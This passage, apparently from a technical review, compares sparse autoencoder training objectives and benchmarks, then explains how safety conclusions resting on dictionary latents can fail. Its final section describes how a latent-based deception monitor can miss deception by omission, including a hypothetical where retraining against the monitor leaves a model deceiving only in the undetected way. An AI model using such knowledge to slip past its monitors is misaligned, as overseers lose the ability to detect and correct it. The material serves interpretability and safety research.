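The loss is the squared error plus a price λ for every latent that fires. The paper compares two codes:

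| | Latents that fire | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per child | k | 0 | λk |
| The parent's direction only | 1 | α²k | α²k + λ |

The parent's direction is at least as cheap when λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k, which gives the threshold

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For k = 3 and α = 0.5, the threshold sparsity penalty is 0.375. At a penalty of 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with separate child latents and 1.05 with the parent alone. At a penalty of 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so the parent alone has the lower loss, although it discards what distinguishes the children.

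The threshold exists only for k ≥ 2. If one child is present, using its own latent adds λ to the loss and using the parent's direction adds λ + α², so conflation never lowers the loss. For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children and falls towards 0.25 as more occur together. A recipe for fruit salad might put several fruits into one activation, but if the members of a family nearly always occur one at a time, there is no such reason for the SAE to merge them. A dictionary too narrow to hold every child could still merge them.

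Neither of these codes keeps both levels. Below the threshold, the code with the lower loss has no latent for fruit, which is complete splitting. A faithful code, with a fruit latent and one latent for each child's specific part, uses k + 1 latents, and its loss is always λ higher than with child latents alone.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that Matryoshka training lowers the threshold at which special cases start to disappear. If the smallest level already holds the parent's direction, each child's specific part is worth a latent only if λ is below α². With the numbers above, the threshold would fall from 0.375 to 0.25. This argument is a heuristic, but it suggests that a Matryoshka SAE could do better on the first-letter test and still lose more of its special cases.

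### Testing the threshold

In the first synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues calculated the losses of both codes on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α². The switch from child codes to the parent code came within 15% of the predicted penalty for every combination. No SAE was trained, so this result mainly confirms the algebra. When they trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16, the SAE kept the parent's direction as well as specific parts of the children.

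The test on a real model used WordNet families and public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160m. The researchers preregistered their measure of conflation, the share of a family's words that have the same strongest latent. Families with a higher threshold should conflate less, so they predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this share and the estimated threshold, but the measured correlation was +0.41.

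Part of the problem was family size. In a family of K words, any one latent gets about 1/K of them by chance, which is 25% in a family of four and 10% in a family of ten. Family size also affects the estimated threshold, because the researchers had to use it in place of k, the number of children present at once. Once they subtracted the chance level, the correlations were close to zero.

They then chose a new statistic on 50 families. It measures how much better the dictionary's directions match the parent than they match the children on average, and the correlations control for family size. With that choice fixed, they tested it on new families:

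| | 50 families used to choose the statistic | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 (75 families) |
| Layer 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 (41 families) |

Groups with randomly exchanged children did not reproduce these correlations, and the results on new families make a chance fit unlikely. But the two layers needed different ways of estimating the parent's direction, and the pattern was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. TopK training also has no sparsity penalty λ to compare with the threshold. The evidence supports a link between how much the children differ and how the dictionary represents them, but it isn't enough to calculate the setting at which a particular family will merge.

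Testing one family for conflation is easier. It takes two probes trained to tell apples from pears, a linear probe on the activations and a k-sparse probe on the latents. If only the probe on the activations succeeds, the dictionary has lost the distinction.

### H-SAE: small dictionaries inside a large one

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, turned the geometry of Park and colleagues into an architecture, the hierarchical SAE or H-SAE. Each latent of an ordinary top-level SAE has a small SAE of its own, called an expert. One activation x passes through it as follows:

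1. The top-level encoder calculates a value for every general latent and keeps the 32 largest.
2. For each of these, a matrix V projects x into a small subspace, with four dimensions if the expert has 16 latents.
3. The expert encodes the result and keeps only its strongest latent, called a sublatent.
4. A matrix U maps the expert's output back to the full space, and the decoder adds it to the general latent's direction.

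The reconstruction is the sum over the active general latents j:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j} \big( z_j\,d_j + U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j\,x) \big)$$

For a corgi, the general latent should represent "dog" and the sublatent what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. A sublatent can fire only when its general latent does, so it can't fire in place of the general latent. Two general latents can still absorb from each other, for example if "short" and "starts with S" are both at the top level.

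The loss includes a second reconstruction error, with a weight of 0.1, that uses only the general latents, so they have to be useful without the specific ones, like the inner level of a Matryoshka SAE. Smaller terms penalize large latent values and overlap between general latents.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. A dictionary of about 16,000 general latents, with 16 sublatents under each, has about 260,000 sublatents in total, but only 32 experts run on each input, so the extra computation is small. One general latent responded to mentions of marriage, including the Serbian "svadba" and the Hindi "shaadi", and had sublatents for engagement and divorce.

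The H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents. The comparison somewhat favours the H-SAE, because it can have up to 64 active latents (32 general latents and their sublatents), while the TopK SAE has 32. The H-SAE also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption rose more slowly with width.

Another test compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of 1,000 English passages and their French, Spanish and German translations. Between English and French, the H-SAE shared about 3.8 of the eight and the TopK SAE about 3.1, which suggests that the H-SAE's top-level latents are slightly more general. The evidence that the sublatents form sensible families is mainly examples that the researchers chose from cases where the sublatents fired strongly.

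### MP-SAE: one latent at a time

An ordinary encoder calculates all latent values in one pass, so a latent can fire merely because its direction overlaps with another's. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this pass with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that explains a signal piece by piece. Their MP-SAE has one set of directions for encoding and decoding, and it repeats these steps:

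1. Start with a remainder equal to the activation, minus the decoder's offset.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every direction, and select the latent with the largest one.
3. Use that dot product as the latent's value, and add value times direction to the reconstruction.
4. Subtract the same amount from the remainder, and return to step 2 until the limit on steps is reached.

In the toy dictionary with latents for French text and legal language, an activation of (2, 0) gave the legal latent a false value of 1.2. Matching pursuit selects the French latent, with direction (1, 0), at a value of 2. This leaves a remainder of zero, so the legal latent stays inactive.

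After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the direction just selected. This suits a parent and child whose own parts are at right angles, because the parent can account for the shared part and the child for the rest. Directions at the same level, such as two siblings, may still overlap. Costa and colleagues call this arrangement conditional orthogonality.

On artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE separated parents from children but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings, as long as the siblings weren't too similar.

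Matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption, however. Suppose the animal direction is (1, 0) and the activation for a mammal is (1, 0.5). If the dictionary has a latent with the full mammal direction, (0.89, 0.45), its dot product with the activation is 1.12, against 1 for the animal latent. The algorithm therefore selects the mammal latent first, which leaves no residual, so the animal latent doesn't fire. Learning the full mammal direction also saves a step, so limiting the number of steps encourages absorption much as TopK does.

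On four image models, the MP-SAE explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Allowing it more steps after training never increases its error, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse if its limit on active latents changes. Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchies, not as a better SAE in general, and warn that choosing latents greedily can miss the best combination.

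### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

A few well-chosen examples can make almost any hierarchy look convincing. Grandien and colleagues therefore set out what a useful one should satisfy and gave each requirement a score that needs no labels:

| Requirement | How to score it |
|---|---|
| A1. Each latent stands for an understandable concept | Average similarity of the images on which it fires, weighted by strength |
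| B1. Children are more specific than their parent | Share of parent-child pairs in which the child scores higher on A1 |
| B2. Siblings belong together | Average similarity between the siblings' strongest images |
| C1. A child implies its parent | Share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires |
| C2. The parent is at least as strong | Share of joint firings on which the parent's value is at least the child's |
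| C3. A general concept usually appears in a specific form | Share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
| C4. Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent's value and its strongest child's, when any child fires |

C1 tests for full absorption, while C2 and C4 test for partial absorption. If a parent fires at 0.22 whenever its child fires at 1.27, as in the toy model with partial absorption, the pair scores perfectly on C1 and zero on C2. C2 needn't hold on every input, because a child can sometimes be stronger for good reason. For example, a model may have high confidence that a picture shows an egg and lower confidence that it shows a hen's egg.

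Most SAEs don't come with parent-child links between latents, so the researchers inferred the links from joint firing. They ignored latents that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images. For each link, they required the parent to be active in at least 90% of the child's firings, weighted by how strongly the child fired. This requirement guarantees a high C1. They then removed very small groups, latents with an implausible number of children, and links already implied by others. To check B1 and B2, they applied the scores to the known classes of ImageNet, a labelled image collection, where 94% of the children were more specific than their parents.

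### What six kinds of SAE learned

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE, with about 6,144 latents each, on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and from Gemma 4's processing of images. Besides TopK, H-SAE and MP-SAE, they included two Matryoshka designs. One nests dictionary sizes, like the Matryoshka SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues. The other nests sparsity limits, so that the same dictionary has to reconstruct the input with 64 active latents, with 128, and so on. The sixth, EWG-SAE, gives separate groups of latents different sparsity penalties. The hierarchies for CLIP had these sizes:

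| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Latents below the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the hierarchies stop at two levels. The exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits, whose parents and children also fired most consistently. But some of its depth may be repetition. About 1,700 of its latents fired on mostly the same images as their closest sibling, and these near-duplicates were mainly at the lower levels.

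Even the plain TopK SAE had sensible families, with specific children and similar siblings, but the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. Both Matryoshka designs did better on joint firing but didn't fix this inconsistency. In every kind of SAE with a hierarchy, many parents became weaker as their children became stronger, so partial absorption persists after Matryoshka training. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent strengths might be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent strengths.

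The H-SAE scored well on joint firing because its design always selects one of a general latent's sublatents when that latent is active. But the links between parents and children had little meaning. B1 was near zero, so the children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many showed no clear concept at all. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no visible connection to either. This contrasts with Muchane and colleagues' examples from text. The difference may come from the image data, or from averaging over all 5,776 sublatents instead of showing the strongest ones. Every expert must also have 16 sublatents, however many natural subtypes its concept has.

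The MP-SAE's empty hierarchy is consistent with how it encodes. Once one latent has explained the shared part of an activation, a latent with a similar direction has little left to explain, so the two rarely fire together. When the researchers instead linked latents by a form of cosine similarity, they got a hierarchy, but parents fired only 12% of the times their children did, and only 3% of the children were more specific than their parents. Recovering a small artificial tree evidently doesn't guarantee a usable hierarchy on real data.

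Some links look wrong but reflect the model accurately. In CLIP, one latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so the shared word apparently led it to group these different scenes. Another latent grouped angels with birds, probably because of their wings. A test based on WordNet would count both as errors, although someone auditing the model would want to know about them.

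## Comparing training objectives

The H-SAE had less absorption than a TopK SAE on text, but its families of latents made little sense on images. Which objective looks better can therefore depend on the test. A higher score may come from better latents, random variation, or a test that measures something other than the quality of the latents. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers use concepts with known labels or artificial data whose features they chose.

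### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench has eight tests. One measures absorption, and another measures how well the language model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Most of the others measure how cleanly the latents separate concepts.

In sparse probing, a probe classifies texts by profession, topic, language or sentiment from k latents. High accuracy at k = 1 shows that one latent carries much of the information about the concept. It doesn't show that the latent fires precisely, since the probe learns its own threshold, or that the decoder direction is right, since the probe never uses the decoder.

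Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on texts where every professor is male and every nurse female. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. SCR then zeroes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier's accuracy improves on balanced texts. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced texts reaches 95%, the score is (75 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.43. A high score suggests that a few latents hold the unwanted concept, but SCR covers only a handful of concept pairs.

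Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class, such as dentists, and compares how much accuracy that class's probe loses with how much the other probes lose. If the dentist probe loses 10 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.08. A low score can mean that the classes share latents, or that each class has more latents than the test removed.

RAVEL tests disentanglement by changing the language model's behaviour, so it provides causal evidence. For example, it copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds (cause) and how well everything else is preserved (isolation). However, the latents are selected by a trained mask, so a dictionary can still score well when it spreads an attribute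 over many latents.

In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from texts on which it fires, then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate it. Ten of the 14 are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. The test starts from the latent's own firings, so it provides little information about recall. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries for a Pythia-1B model with random weights scored only slightly below those for the trained model.

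Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs, all trained on the same text in the same order. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK. Above 200, the lead often disappeared. They advise against combining the test results into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

### Artificial data with 16,384 known features

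SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides the answer key that language models lack. Its activations have 768 dimensions and are sums of features with known directions:

- **Superposition:** There are 16,384 features. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, which the researchers estimate is similar to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.
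- **Hierarchy:** 10,880 features form 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. A child occurs only with its parent and never with a sibling.
- **Frequency and correlation:** The commonest features occur in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%, with weak random correlations between them. An average input contains 34 features.

The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, so most features have no latent of their own, as is probably true of language models.

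Two scores measure recovery of the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features when they are paired one to one to maximize total similarity. The F1 score measures whether each latent fires when its closest feature is present.

In the fully absorbed pair from the 100-input example, the MCC and average F1 are both high, although the parent latent misses every input with the child. The MCC is 0.85 because the parent latent's direction is perfect and the child latent's similarity to the child feature is 0.71. The average F1 is 0.94, with 0.89 for the parent latent and 1 for the child latent.

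In the main experiment, with five seeds at each L0, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but explained relatively little variance. MP-SAEs explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell between the two, with similar results. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.97. The features are exactly linear here, so the gap must come from the SAEs and their training.

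The ranking depends on the data. Two thirds of the features belong to trees with frequent parent features and rarer children, the structure Matryoshka SAEs were designed for. When the researchers made feature strengths vary widely, plain L1 SAEs had the best MCC.

### How MP-SAEs fit noise

At each step, an MP-SAE can choose among thousands of directions, and one of them will partly match even a random remainder. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 1.7% of a random remainder's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. After 25 such steps, the reconstruction can improve considerably even if the MP-SAE hasn't identified any feature that is present.

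Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions decreased, variance explained fell for every design except the MP-SAE, whose variance explained rose while its MCC and F1 fell. This is less likely with an ordinary encoder because it computes every latent from the original activation rather than from what remains after subtracting the contributions of other latents.

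### Which scores can be trusted

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench's general quality tests. These include sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

To measure random variation, he ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the gap to be reliable at the 95% level. Averaging over repeated tests lowers this threshold. His formula gives about 2.3s for three repeats and 1.5s for five, although the paper's text quotes lower multipliers.

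He then followed four dictionaries through training on 1.5 billion tokens, because a useful score should rise as a dictionary improves. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared each one's MCC with its scores on artificial versions of the tests. He could not do this for automated interpretability and RAVEL, which need real language.

| Test | Smallest reliable gap | Rank correlation with MCC | During training |
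|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.004 | Not reported separately | Rises |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | Rises |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.004 | Not testable | Rises |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Not testable | Rises |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.031 | 0.65 | Falls in two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.039 | −0.03 | Rises |
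| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.039 | 0.60 | Falls |

Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. A perfect dictionary, made of the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. On altered versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. For TPP with 10 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference between scores is larger than the average score of 0.025.

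The other tests passed, with reservations. Shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary makes it useless for steering, but left its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability essentially unchanged. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each varied by about 0.02 between repeats, but their average varied by only 0.001. The two scores evidently move in opposite directions, so only the average is reliable. Sparse probing also reaches a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single artificial features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

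Even the better tests often fail to detect small differences between dictionaries. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation: four measures of reconstruction or live latents, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. The rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.44 when the dictionaries came from clearly different designs, but only 0.08 for the similar variants.

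The audit weakens some of the earlier evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were two of the five tests on which they led. Their lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL remains. SCR and TPP also favoured different settings in the experiments with reweighted Matryoshka levels, a disagreement that now seems more likely to come from faults in the tests than from the dictionaries.

### Iterative inference

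MP-SAEs show that a more flexible way of choosing latents can overfit, but BeFOND suggests that it doesn't have to. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the method, which has no encoder. It starts with a low probability that each latent is active and revises all the probabilities together over several steps. Latents with overlapping directions suppress one another, so evidence already explained by one latent counts less towards the others.

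In their example, a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. Each has a prior probability of 10%. If the roof gives no clue, the correct probability of the sprinkler is 29%. If the roof is wet, rain becomes nearly certain and the sprinkler's probability drops to 3%. BeFOND's estimate drops from 23% to 2%, while a fitted one-pass encoder's estimate drops only from 14% to 6%. The researchers prove that an encoder using one fixed projection per latent generally can't calculate such probabilities exactly when directions overlap. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but not TopK SAEs, in which each latent's firing depends on all the others.

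BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. Ordinary gradient descent updates a feature's direction in proportion to how often the feature occurs. When frequencies range from 40% to 0.05%, the slowest direction takes at least 800 times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. BeFOND rescales the updates to remove this difference, and removes it completely if the average activity it infers matches its prior.

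On SynthSAEBench, Vafaii and colleagues got these MCC values with 4,096 latents, averaged here over three seeds:

| Design | 768 dimensions | 384 dimensions (more overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| MP-SAE | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.60 | 0.59 |

MP-SAEs may fit noise, but the second column shows that their directions degrade less than those of Matryoshka SAEs when features overlap heavily.

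On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, BeFOND reached a single-latent accuracy of 0.789 on sae-probes, against 0.774 for Matryoshka. Its RAVEL score was 0.827, against 0.748 for BatchTopK. Both differences are well above the smallest reliable difference. After about 6 million tokens, BeFOND matched the single-latent accuracy of a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens.

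That saves a lot of data but not necessarily computation, because BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same text. In that time, BatchTopK could have processed at least 600 million tokens instead of 50 million, and the published comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with that much text.

### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Train each objective at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, and compare the whole curves. Designs with a sparsity penalty rarely hit a target exactly, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust λ automatically during training. Count every active latent, including the sublatents of an H-SAE.
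2. Match the width, and report how many latents are alive.
3. Use the same text in the same order, and report training time. If the new objective is slower, also give the baseline a longer run with equal computation.
4. Tune the baseline as carefully as the new objective.
5. Train at least three seeds of each. Repeating the evaluation on one dictionary measures only the noise of the test.
6. Report reconstruction beside recovery, absorption and precision, because a good score on one can hide a failure on another.
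7. Include a random dictionary with the same L0. In Chanin's audit, one reached 0.74 on sparse probing, against 0.86 for the real dictionary, so 0.74 is not evidence of learning.

This comparison is practical on Gemma 2 2B. A run of 300 million tokens with 32,768 latents took Chanin about three hours on one H100 GPU. Comparing two objectives at five L0 values with three seeds each would require 30 runs, or about 90 GPU-hours, plus time for evaluation and any longer baseline runs.

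### Objectives against failures

The table compares each objective with an ordinary SAE, usually BatchTopK or TopK. "Untested" means only that the work discussed so far includes no known direct measurement.

| Objective | Absorption | Splitting | Composition | Hedging | Dead latents | Conflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Worsens | Worsens at low L0 | Untested |
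| Reweighted Matryoshka | Reduces | Reduces | Untested | Leaves (toy data) | Untested | Untested |
| Matryoshka with distilled core | Reduces | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| OrtSAE | Reduces | Untested | Reduces | Untested | Worsens | Untested |
| C²R | Reduces | Reduces slightly | Untested | Untested | Worsens slightly | Untested |
| H-SAE | Reduces | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
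| MP-SAE | Reduces (toy data) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Reduces (artificial data) | Untested |
| BeFOND | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Reduces (artificial data) | Untested |

Only the absorption column is nearly full, and most of its entries come from first-letter tasks. An objective can therefore look like a general improvement when researchers have measured only the failure it was designed to reduce. There is a theoretical argument that Matryoshka training worsens conflation, but no direct test. Standard Matryoshka SAEs have the broadest supporting evidence, and hedging is the main failure to check for before relying on one.

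### The size of the tested models

Most of these comparisons use Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, or smaller models. The largest models tested have 8 or 9 billion. Current frontier models are far larger, though their developers rarely publish exact sizes.

Results don't always carry over even between small models, as Karvonen and colleagues found with Pythia-160M and Jin and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B. Anyone choosing an objective for a much larger model should repeat the comparison on that model, at the layer they plan to use.

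## Checking a safety conclusion that rests on a dictionary

No training objective removes every failure, so anyone who draws a conclusion about safety from a dictionary has to check the latents behind it. Four common claims can each be false for reasons that the dictionary itself doesn't reveal:

| Claim | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| "The latent is silent, so the behaviour is absent" | Absorption silences the latent on some kinds of case, or splitting has left it with only one kind |
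| "Removing the latent changed nothing, so the model does not use the concept" | Other latents still supply the concept's direction, or it lies in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct |
| "This small circuit explains the behaviour" | Absorption or composition has merged separate steps into one latent, or the circuit leaves out latents that a change would activate |
| "No latent for this concept exists, so the model lacks it" | The dictionary split the concept, conflated it with others, never learned it, or has a latent for it with a misleading description |

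### When a latent is silent

In this invented example, a developer uses one latent to monitor a model for deception. In a test with 1,000 deceptive answers, the latent fires on 950, so its recall is 95%. The 50 it misses are the only answers in the test that mislead by leaving something out. It may miss them because a latent for omissions has absorbed the general deception direction.

Omissions make up 5% of the deceptive answers in the test. If they make up a share s in real use, the latent's recall there is 1 − s. Another detector might also miss 50 answers in the test, but spread them evenly, at 5% of every kind. The two detectors have the same test score, but their recall differs once the mix changes:

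| Share of omissions | Latent that misses every omission | Detector that misses 5% of every kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the test) | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 40% | 60% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 95% |

The share of deception that is by omission can change when the model is given a different job. A model that gives financial advice might deceive by omission more often than one that writes code. The share can also change because of the monitor. Suppose the developer retrains the model to avoid answers that set off the alarm, and this removes exactly those answers. The model then deceives only by omission, which the alarm doesn't detect.

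Reading the misses is enough to notice the problem. If the latent missed every kind equally often, two randomly chosen misses would both be omissions only about one time in 400.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in a real latent, a Gemma Scope latent for the phrase "living room". Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the same text translated into French. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The latent didn't fire on the French phrase, and it responded less strongly to translations into other languages than to the English original.

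The cause of this gap is unknown. If the dictionary has separate latents for other languages, the concept has split. If a French latent has taken over a direction that both languages share, the cause is absorption. Or the original latent may only ever have represented the English words.

### Latents compared with linear probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared latents with linear probes for detecting harmful user intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

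Their 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers also included some harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example ones that only asked how many words a harmful-looking text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that didn't appear in training.

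The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new ones. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Sparse probes with about 20 latents classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The comparison slightly favours the linear probe because the researchers used latents to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, then removed them before training the probes. If the differences had remained, the linear probe might have relied on them and done worse on new prompts.

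Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to select the best of several ordinary methods, then repeated the selection with SAE probes as an additional option. With plenty of training data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but adding the option slightly lowered average test performance. It also did not improve average performance when data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. With mislabelled training data, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

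An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Those probes used the highest value that each latent reached anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use the whole prompt too. For detecting deception, Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organization, in which linear probes also outperformed SAE probes.

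Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the opposite result. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built detectors of names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese technology company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, it trained them only on artificial messages. On real messages, SAE probes had higher recall than probes on the raw activations, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. A small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on how strictly a detection had to match. On English-only data, SAE probes had no advantage over activation probes. The successful detectors used the whole dictionary as input, so the result doesn't support relying on a single latent.

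### Choosing latents by their descriptions

An auditor often looks for a latent by searching the descriptions a language model has written for the whole dictionary. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for detecting concepts and steering. They took 500 descriptions of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it and confusing texts that used related words in another sense.

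The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines fluency, relevance to the user's request, and presence of the concept. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
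| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Both this method and the linear probe learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

Choosing the latent with the same 144 examples closed about 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and linear probes. The SAEs had therefore done poorly mostly because the descriptions were trusted, not because suitable latents were missing. The word counter did almost as well as the best latents, so many of the texts must have been easy to classify by their vocabulary. Subtle deception would probably be harder to detect.

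The descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the descriptions for "Italy" would not have found it.

### How much of the gap comes from absorption or splitting

None of these comparisons tested whether absorption or splitting caused the misses. Smith and colleagues mention absorption only as a known flaw of SAEs. Goodfire lists several possible explanations for why its dictionary generalized well. It suspects that one reason is less splitting, because the dictionary was fairly narrow, with eight latents per activation dimension instead of the 32 common in earlier work.

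In the study of harmful intent, probes with five or more latents came much closer to the linear probe than any single latent did, which is some indirect evidence that several latents shared the concept. However, a linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, compared with only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts. Absorption and splitting move a direction from one latent to others but can leave the reconstruction unchanged, so neither would by itself cause this drop. The dictionary had probably also failed to learn some of the relevant directions.

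Another possibility is that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept, and the linear probe combines many weaker signals, such as danger, profanity and phrases typical of jailbreaks. In that case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for harmful intent, and a monitor based on one latent would still fail.

The best direct evidence that absorption makes a detector fail is still the "short" example in *A is for Absorption*. Nobody has shown this happening in a detector for deception or harmful intent.

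### When removing a latent changes nothing

Researchers often test whether a model uses a concept by setting the concept's latent to zero. This can change the model's output only on inputs where the latent fires. In the toy model of absorption, an input with both parent and child has the activation p + c, but the parent latent is already zero. Setting it to zero therefore has no effect, even though the parent's direction is fully present in the activation.

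With partial absorption, the parent latent might fire at 0.22 when the parent feature has strength 1. Removing the latent then leaves 78% of the parent's direction in place. Splitting reduces the average effect of removing a latent. If ten latents divide a concept equally and never fire together, removing one affects a tenth of the concept's occurrences.

Removing a group of latents helps only if the researcher has found them all. A complementary test takes the concept's direction out of the activation without using the dictionary. If p is the direction of a linear probe, scaled to length one, the edited activation is

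$$x' = x - (x \cdot p)\,p$$

Removing the parent's direction p from the input p + c leaves c, whichever latent supplied that direction. If the behaviour still doesn't change, the evidence that the model doesn't use the concept is stronger but not conclusive. The model could represent the concept along another direction, at another token or in a later layer. If the behaviour does change, the cause could be a related concept whose direction overlaps with p.

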